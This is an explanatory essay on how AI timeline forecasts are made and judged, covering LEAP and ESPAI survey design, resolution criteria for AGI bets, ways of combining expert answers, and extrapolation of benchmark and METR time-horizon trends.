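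The argument for the method is that a forecaster's best guess at the other group's answer is usually their best guess at the truth, if that group is well informed and trying to be accurate. The argument is weaker for someone with private information. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model do something remarkable will score worse by taking that into account, because the other group hasn't seen it. And if both groups share a mistaken belief, everyone who holds it gets a good score.

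Reciprocal scoring compares one group's forecasts with another's and does not determine whether the event happens. A panel vote does, but people forecasting the vote have to predict how their colleagues will vote, as the first LEAP results showed.

### The mistake in the first LEAP report

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP panelists descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress up to the end of 2030. It then asked them to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

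The institute's report first presented these numbers as probabilities, with the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure of it would both answer "30%". Bouchard compares this to an election forecast, where a predicted 55% share of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning.

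Suppose that a panelist thinks there is a chance p that slow progress will really be the best match. Let a be the share of the panel that would then choose "slow", and let b be the share that would choose it anyway if another scenario fitted better. The expected share is

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

An expected share of 30% fits very different values of p:

| Share choosing "slow" if it fits best (a) | Share choosing it if it doesn't (b) | Chance that it fits best (p) |
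|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 35% | 5% | 83% |
| 30% | 30% | Any value |

The panelist expects a unanimous and correct panel only in the top row, which makes the vote share equal to the probability there. In the bottom row, the panelist expects the same vote whatever happens, so the answer contains no information about AI.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Bouchard uses the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will know, so the true share will be close to either 0% or 100%. For someone who gives an eruption a 30% chance, the best answer is 0%, the more likely result, if forecasts are scored by absolute error. LEAP used squared error, which makes the best answer 30%, the average of the possible results weighted by their probability.

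The institute's reading can be defended, because a predicted vote share equals a probability when forecasts are scored by squared error and the panel can be relied on to agree. But AI progress is much harder to classify than a volcanic eruption, and few people filling in a long survey will work out the best answer under its scoring rule. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misunderstood the question.

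A LEAP report author at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, arguing that the question relied on intersubjective resolution, and agreed to add that each scenario was only the "best matching" one. By 2 December 2025, the institute had gone further and corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the answers accurately, but we still don't know how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

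### Did the "slow" scenario anchor the answers?

Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It was the lowest option, and panelists couldn't choose "none of these". In that scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It resolves most customer complaints, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard calls this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and argues that presenting it as the minimum anchored the answers towards faster progress. As evidence that the baseline is too high, Bouchard notes that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect such household robots until mid-2032.

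The report's author replied that the phrase "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, since anyone who expects stagnation can choose the slow scenario as the closest. The institute wanted to keep the number of scenarios small, and other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. Some people had also complained that the slow scenario had already happened.

Bouchard's description of the scenario is exaggerated. AI in the scenario rarely solves difficult research problems and can't write a good novel without heavy human editing, so it falls far below LEAP's own standard for AGI. By 2026, the software part also looked fairly modest, given METR's result for the Mythos preview.

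But the complaint about anchoring doesn't depend on the scenario being close to AGI. A panelist who expects stagnation and one who expects steady improvement both have to choose "slow", so the results can't distinguish them. The word "slow" also suggests that this much progress is the least a sensible person would expect. To find out how much this changed the answers, the institute would have to run an experiment, such as giving half the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI stays roughly as it was in 2025, and comparing the results.

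Some of the scenarios' criteria were well written. The institute told panelists to consider capabilities and ignore adoption. A capability counted only if the AI's computing cost was no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same time, and generally only if the AI was at least as reliable as people who did the task for a living.

### Contracts and bets

Questions that people bet on don't always have better criteria. On Manifold, where users bet with play money, one market had the title *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* When it opened, the Metaculus median for its weak AGI question was 18 October 2025. The Manifold market would resolve to yes if weak AGI had arrived and "industry experts" agreed.

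The market's creator didn't say which experts had to agree, or how many. One trader relied on the Metaculus criteria, betting "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule. Another refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased. The market's price was 29% at one point, but it combined bets on at least two different events.

OpenAI and Microsoft had much more at stake, because their partnership agreement gave Microsoft some rights only until OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 they announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI could otherwise have ended some of its obligations by declaring AGI. But the announcement didn't include a definition for the panel to apply. With a contract like this, outside forecasters may know who will decide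 whether AGI has been reached but have little idea what the decision will be.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, set more specific criteria in a bet they made in December 2024. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. On the money alone, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even (20,000 / 22,000).

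Some of the tasks are fairly concrete, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but three require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Completing the other seven tasks wouldn't be enough for Brundage to win. The judges would also have to accept at least one of the prize-level tasks, so the result may depend on their taste.

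### A checklist for writing criteria

A forecaster can catch most of these problems before publishing a question by checking the following points:

1. **Verdicts.** Invent a clear success, a clear failure and a borderline case, and ask two people to judge them from the written criteria alone. If they disagree, rewrite the criteria.
2. **Threshold.** Replace words such as "reliably" and "Nobel-level" with a score, a number of tasks and a number of attempts.
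3. **System.** Say whether one model must do everything, which tools it may use, how much people may help, and whether a refusal counts as a failure.
4. **Testing.** Say who will run the test and pay for it, and what happens if nobody does.
5. **Judges.** Name them and their replacements, and exclude anyone who would profit from the verdict.
6. **Date.** Choose between the day on which the system first works, the day on which its developer announces it, the day on which it goes on sale and the day on which judges confirm the result.
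7. **Versions.** Fix the version of any benchmark and the year of any human comparison, and keep a public record of changes to the wording.
8. **Probability.** If a panel will decide, ask forecasters for their own probability of the event separately from their prediction of the vote.

Borderline cases are easy to neglect because criteria usually seem clear to the person who wrote them. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a January prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of AI proofs, the prediction seemed obviously wrong, but when the forecaster checked, the result was more ambiguous.

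### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

The "AGI 2027" prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026* fails almost every point on the checklist. Even its deadline is unclear. As Lee notes, Benaich published the report on 8 October 2026 and its predictions are for the following 12 months, so "2027" could mean by October or by the end of the year. Here is one way to make the prediction judgeable:

> Will any company have an AI system on sale on 31 December 2027 that passes the following test? Testers with no financial ties to the company choose 30 mainly non-physical occupations at random from the US government's list and collect ten real work tasks from each. The AI system does all 300 tasks, with one attempt at each, no human help and only the tools that ordinary customers get. Refusing a task counts as failing it. A professional with at least five years' experience in the occupation does the same tasks without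 AI, and three other professionals compare the results without knowing which are the AI's. The system passes if at least two of the three rate its work as equal to or better than the professional's on 270 or more tasks, and if using it for the tasks costs no more than five times the professionals' pay. The testers have until 30 June 2028 to finish, but they must use the version that was on sale on 31 December 2027. If nobody has run the test by then, five judges named in advance vote on whether any system on sale at the deadline would have passed. A majority of the five decides, and the question is void if fewer than three vote.

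This event requires less than LEAP's definition of AGI. A sample of 30 occupations can't show that an AI system is good enough in every occupation, and an experienced professional may be well below the 90th percentile. Benaich may have meant something harder or easier, but readers would at least know what he was predicting.

Luck would still affect a borderline result. If successes on different tasks are independent, an AI system that would succeed on 87% of all such tasks has about a 7% chance of reaching 270 out of 300. The chance is roughly even for a system at 90% and about 98% for one at 93%. If a system tends to do well or badly on all ten tasks from the same occupation, the result would be less predictable than these figures suggest, and the testers should sample more occupations with fewer tasks from each.

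## Asking experts and combining their answers

After choosing an event and its criteria, a forecaster can ask people for probabilities. This involves deciding whom to invite, wording the question, fitting a full probability curve to each person's few answers, and combining the curves into one. Some of these choices can move the final date by decades. Anyone can see how by reanalysing the 2023 round of ESPAI, whose data are public.

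### Whom to invite, and who replies

AI Impacts ran its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* in October 2023. It wrote to every researcher it could contact who had published in the previous year at any of five major AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 20,000 people. About 15% responded, giving a sample of 2,778.

Inviting authors means the organisers don't have to judge who counts as an expert, but it leaves out people who have stopped publishing. The 2024 round used the same six venues. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at these venues.

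More replies from those companies would probably have made the dates earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from universities such as Stanford. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. The sample is too small to show how large this difference is across the field, and it's unclear which group to trust more. Company researchers see models before the public does, but they chose to work on something they presumably expected to matter, and many own shares in their companies.

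People who reply to a survey may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to limit this difference by paying respondents $50, sending many reminders, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared the people who replied with a large number of those who didn't. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Their underrepresentation makes the published date a little too late.

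The error is small, though. If half of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up about 42% of the respondents. Restoring the missing 8 percentage points would bring the date forward by roughly 0.08 × 11 years, which is less than a year.

That kind of check only works for characteristics the organisers can look up. A researcher who thinks forecasting AGI is a waste of time may delete the email, and the organisers can't detect that from a table of universities. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of those wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve answers can't show whether the people who didn't respond would have given later dates.

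Skipped questions are much less of a concern, because on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The 2023 sample is smaller for individual questions because AI Impacts showed most questions to a random subset of participants. As a result, 1,714 people estimated dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

### Every task or every occupation

Because AI Impacts divided the respondents at random, the HLMI and FAOL groups should have had similar views about AI. These are the years in which each round's combined forecast reached 50%:

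| Survey | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Since occupations consist of tasks, the FAOL date should be no later than the HLMI date. The gap between them fell below sixty years for the first time in the 2024 round, but it is still far too large to ignore. Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but offer several possibilities.

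One difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars and other catastrophes. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, the probability of HLMI reached 80% in 2110, the same year that the probability of FAOL reached 50%. If researchers saw a 37.5% chance of a catastrophe that would permanently prevent automation, that would explain the gap, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5.

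But the catastrophe explanation doesn't fit the earlier part of the curves. The probability of HLMI by 2051 is a little over 50%, so the same catastrophe would leave FAOL at about 32%, but the actual figure was 20%. The explanation also requires hundreds of people to have given catastrophe a large role in their answers without being prompted.

The preceding questions seem a more likely cause. Before asking about FAOL, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all of them. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science, so many were thinking of work like their own.

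The HLMI group had instead considered a few narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a new one by Taylor Swift. Researchers expected most of the 39 tasks on the list to be feasible within ten years. Those examples may have made "every task" sound less difficult.

The two groups may also have understood the key words differently. "Task" can suggest short, well-specified work, perhaps done at a desk, while an occupation includes physical work and responsibilities that are hard to write down. "Full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens in the economy, even though respondents were told to think about feasibility. Sandkühler and colleagues noticed possible misreadings of this kind when they tested the questions.

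There is some evidence that the HLMI group didn't take "every task" literally. One of the 39 tasks was solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, or by around 2050, three years after the 50% date for HLMI. Different samples of people answered the two questions, and some of these problems may be beyond human workers too, in which case HLMI wouldn't have to solve them. Still, the answers suggest that the group hadn't carefully considered the hardest tasks.

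AI Impacts could separate these explanations with an experiment. It could give half of the FAOL group the instruction about disruption, and ask a random half of each group about tasks or occupations only after their main forecast. If the gap were smaller among people who forecast before seeing these examples, that would suggest the examples were contributing to it.

Articles that report a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

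### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also put its timing questions in two forms. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities and filled in the years, and the other half saw fixed years and filled in the probabilities. Adamczewski gives the median raw answers for HLMI in 2023:

| Form of the question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
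| What is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30% and 50% |

The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. The second group gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. Sandkühler and colleagues fitted curves to all the answers and put the 50% point at 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second.

The effect also appears with much more ordinary questions. When AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when it asked others for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

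Asking for probabilities at fixed years may produce later dates because people take hints from the years listed, though nobody has shown this. Ten years looks soon on a list that ends with forty, so a low probability seems appropriate, whereas people asked to supply the year themselves have no such scale. Fixed years also produced later dates in the earlier rounds. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it weights them equally. Its 2023 headline estimate would have been about 2040 with only fixed probabilities and about 2057 with only fixed years.

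The survey is better at showing how opinion changes, because AI Impacts repeats both forms in every round. In 2022, the combined forecast from the two forms was that HLMI was 37 years away. In 2023, the forecast was only 34 years, even from the form that produces later dates. The wording can't explain that change, and apparently the larger sample can't either, since adding four new venues in 2023 had no notable effect on the answers.

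### Fitting a curve to three answers

Each respondent supplies only three points, so an analyst who wants a probability for any other year has to draw a curve through them. AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened within t years as

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx.

Here k controls the shape of the curve and θ stretches or compresses it in time. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared errors, Σ(pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ is the respondent's probability for year tᵢ.

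Imagine a respondent who gave exactly the median answers in the first row of the table, with 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 gives 10%, 50% and 88%, so it fits well. It can also be used to compare the two forms of the question:

| Years from the survey | Curve through the fixed-probability medians | Median answer to the fixed-year question |
|---|---|---|
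| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |

Some respondents' answers are harder to fit. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can always match two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the method tended to match two of the points closely and ignore the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance that the event would happen within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, almost eliminating the 10% chance that it would take longer.

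The squared error hardly registers this. It treats the change from 90% to 99.98% as about as bad as a change from 50% to 40%, because both are differences of around ten percentage points. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

The log loss is about 0.53 higher than for a perfect fit in the first case and 0.02 higher in the second, so it penalizes the first error roughly 26 times as heavily.

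He also replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points. These match people's answers more closely, but they barely changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the gamma curves already fit acceptably.

A bigger weakness is that all gamma curves eventually reach 100%, so the method can't represent a belief that the event will never happen. This matters most for FAOL. In the fixed-year form of the question, AI Impacts asked for the chance of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. For a respondent who gave those answers, the year in which the chance reaches 50% is far outside the period they considered. That year comes from the shape of the curve, and the respondent might have said that full automation would never come.

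### Combining the curves

The next step is to turn all of these individual curves into one. AI Impacts took the mean of the probabilities in each year. If Fᵢ(t) is the curve for person i, and there are n people, the combined curve is

F(t) = (1/n) × ΣFᵢ(t).

Adamczewski took the median instead. The two methods can give very different results when people disagree strongly. Here are five invented forecasters:

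| Year | Chance that each forecaster gives | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 1%, 2%, 5%, 60%, 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 2150 | 8%, 40%, 95%, 97%, 100% | 68% | 95% |

In 2050 two optimists pull the mean far above the median, and in 2150 two doubters pull it far below. The median curve therefore starts lower, rises faster and ends higher, which makes the group look more certain than it is. The real FAOL answers have this pattern. For the years around 2080 to 2100, Adamczewski found one big cluster of respondents with probabilities near 0% and another near 100%. A mean of 50% would describe hardly any of them, but the median could jump from one cluster to the other if a few people changed their answers.

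A third method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The analyst multiplies the odds of all n forecasters together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski's example has two forecasters, one who says 1% and one who says 10%:

- The ordinary mean is (1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.5%.
- The odds are 1/99 and 1/9. Their geometric mean is √(1/99 × 1/9) = 0.0335, and 0.0335 / 1.0335 is about 3.2%.

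If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity to low forecasts is an advantage if the forecaster has good reasons for such a low number, and a disadvantage if they are overconfident.

The method fails for ESPAI because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the product of the odds zero, however many people disagree. An analyst could raise every 0% to 1%, or to 0.1%, but the result would depend largely on the value chosen. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives about the same result as the geometric mean of odds when answers below 10% are raised to 10% and answers above 90% are lowered to 90%. This adjustment discards a lot of information, especially since AI Impacts had asked half of the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

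His preferred forecast uses flexible curves and the median, and gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight as two versions of the same question. It differs considerably from the original results:

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

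(Adamczewski's code gives 2110 for the middle FAOL date, where Sandkühler and colleagues published 2116.)

The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either forecast it replaces. An average of the two original curves could not reach 80% before both of them, so the early date comes from switching from the mean to the median. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and moderate confidence in combining HLMI with FAOL. If the two groups of respondents were imagining different events, 2073 isn't the forecast date for either event.

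He argues for combining them anyway because people will quote one number whatever the organisers do, and because AI Impacts already merges the two forms of the question, even though those also produce different answers. That is a fair reply to anyone who accepts the 2047 figure. But the two forms ask about the same event, while HLMI and FAOL may be different events.

The table also helps explain why the dates move so much between rounds. After 2047, the HLMI curve takes 63 years to climb from 50% to 80%, or about half a percentage point per year. So when the HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047, the chance of HLMI by 2060 rose by about six or seven points, perhaps a little more because the curve is steeper at first. Opinion did change, but less dramatically than "13 years earlier in a single year" suggests. The FAOL curve takes more than 700 years to make the same climb, so tiny changes in the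 answers can move its 50% date by decades.

### What the range around a forecast means

Sandkühler and colleagues drew a narrow band around the combined forecast to show how much the average might have changed if AI Impacts had surveyed other researchers from the same population. The band narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, although the researchers agreed no more than before. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph.

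Adamczewski instead shows the middle half of the respondents, whose estimates of the chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048 range from 1% to 60%. The researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked how far their view of HLMI differed from that of a typical AI researcher, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

### Asking the same people again

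AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round of ESPAI. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys the same panel every month, which makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

For example, the institute asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New people joining the panel can't have caused these increases. In the comparison, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs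 by more than one.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, also separate two kinds of uncertainty, which they can do because each expert gives a range as well as a best guess. The total variance of the group's forecasts is

average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts.

Across all the questions, disagreement between the experts' best guesses accounts for about half of the total variance, and the experts' own uncertainty accounts for the other half. If the experts all came to the same best guess but each remained as unsure as before, the variance would halve. The standard deviation would fall by only about 29% (1 − √0.5), so much of the uncertainty about AI would remain.

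In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided one of ESPAI's problems by asking separately whether AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if so, when. Panelists who doubted that AGI would arrive this century could say so without inventing a distant year for it. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050.

If we account for the 80% and draw a straight line between 2050 and the experts' 75% date of 2065, the unconditional median is around 2057. The true curve is probably steeper just after 2050 than just before 2065, which would make the median slightly earlier.

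The more serious problem is that 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers. The following invented panels of three experts have the same medians for both questions:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both panels: chance of AGI before 2100 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Panel A: chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 50% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
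| Panel A: overall chance by 2050 | 47.5% | 72% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Panel B: chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 20% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Panel B: overall chance by 2050 | 19% | 72% | 25% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40% for both panels, but the median expert's overall chance is 47.5% in Panel A and 25% in Panel B. The difference depends on whether the experts most confident that AGI will come also expect it soon. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

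LEAP's dates are also hard to reconcile with ESPAI's. The ESPAI date for HLMI is 2042, eight years before LEAP's 2050 for AGI, even though on most readings HLMI is much harder to achieve, since it includes physical work and has a stricter cost limit. LEAP's date may be later partly because its system has to be on sale and convince most of the panel, which would add some delay. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who was asked and how the questions were worded.

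The wording can matter even more when a poll offers only a few options. Playtech.ro reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, but 52.4% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% gave both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough very soon. Others probably didn't check whether their answers were consistent, and the poll didn't ask for probabilities, which might have made them notice any inconsistency.

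### Does expertise in AI help?

Sandkühler and colleagues think AI researchers are in a good position to make educated guesses because they know the technology and have watched it develop. But Sandkühler and colleagues also acknowledge that these researchers may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. One such factor is how much money investors will provide in future years.

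AI Impacts replies to such doubts in its *FAQ* by pointing out that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to regulate a technology, or to leave it alone, relies on some view of the future, often an unstated one. The guesses of thousands of relatively well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

AI Impacts also concedes that the researchers' answers differ so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, although their combined forecast could still be good. Averaging reduces the effect of independent mistakes, because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late, but it doesn't correct mistakes that people share. If the fixed-year question makes nearly everyone give later dates, surveying 20,000 people instead of 200 won't remove that bias.

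Other critics think the respondents are unrepresentative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. It focuses on the result for human extinction, for which the median estimate was 5% in most versions of the question. AI Impacts replies that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who were therefore unlikely to have taken part out of concern about them. This is good evidence against such a bias in the extinction result, but weaker evidence about the dates, because people who are excited about AI could also be keener to reply, and they might expect HLMI early without worrying about it.

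Older surveys are a reason not to read too much into the trend. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which first appeared in a short version in 2014, Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts about an easier milestone than HLMI. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those dates are close to the ones LEAP's experts gave in 2026, after a decade of progress that surprised many people. Experts seem to have become more pessimistic between the 2014 poll and ESPAI's 2016 forecast of 2061, then more optimistic by LEAP's forecast of 2050, but much of that movement could come from differences in who was surveyed and which event they were asked about.

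LEAP allows a rough test of whether experts' lack of forecasting skill matters. Its superforecasters mostly know less about AI than its experts do, but have proven skill as forecasters. They gave the same 80% chance of AGI before 2100 as the experts, and their conditional median was three years earlier, a far smaller gap than the 17 years between the results from the two forms of ESPAI's question. Both groups could still be wrong in the same way, since they read much of the same news and research.

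## Extending benchmark trends into the future

To extend a benchmark trend, a forecaster has to choose a measure, transform it so that steady progress looks like a straight line, and fit the line. The forecaster then has to choose the value that will count as the arrival of advanced AI and state how uncertain the resulting date is. Anyone who disagrees with one of these choices can change it and recalculate, which is hard to do with an expert's intuition.

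### Turning percentages into log-odds

Most benchmark scores are percentages, which rarely rise in a straight line even when progress is steady. Todd gives this as one reason his early benchmark forecasts were too low. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%.

Forecasters can put scores on a better scale by converting them to log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction,

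log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 2% has log-odds of ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89, and a score of 4% has log-odds of −3.18, so the step between them is 0.71. Other steps have these sizes:

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

The scale is symmetric, so an AI system that halves its failures by going from 96% to 98% has improved by as much as one that doubles its successes by going from 2% to 4%.

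The choice of scale makes a big difference to a forecast. Suppose that the best score on an invented benchmark rises from 5% to 20% in one year. Here are three ways to continue the trend:

| Years from now | Add 15 points a year | Multiply by 4 each year | Add 1.56 to the log-odds each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 80% | 54% |
| 2 | 50% | 320% | 85% |
| 3 | 65% | 1,280% | 96% |

Multiplying the score by a constant factor each year approximates the log-odds trend well while scores are very low, but it soon gives scores above 100%. Adding a constant number of points each year gives possible scores for a few years, but it gives 50% when the log-odds trend reaches 85%.

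Log-odds also magnify the effect of luck near 0% and 100%. On a benchmark with 50 questions, one lucky guess can raise a score from 2% to 4%, which can look like months of progress. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds. And if 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system will score only 97%, and a forecaster could mistake that plateau for a slowdown in AI.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between AI systems. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. That is a short record for forecasting the next ten years, so forecasters need measures that cover many generations of AI.

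### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as how long skilled humans take to complete tasks that the AI succeeds at 50% of the time.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task that takes a person three seconds is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

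METR first timed professionals, who had an average of about five years' experience, on the tasks. It set each task's length at the geometric mean of the time taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

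To get from these results to a horizon, METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. A computer searches for the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

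The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days. To see how much this estimate depended on the particular tasks and attempts, they resampled both at random 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. The middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days.

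The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. If METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would barely change the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and an AI usually finishes them much faster. The AI's chance of success varies between two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that tracks the results, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

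### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

Half the time isn't reliable enough for most work, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. At p = 0.8 the log-odds are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386, and solving the formula for t gives

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386 / b).

For the Mythos preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, then b is 0.585 and the curve gives these chances of success:

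| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 12% |

The last row extends the curve far beyond the evidence, because METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

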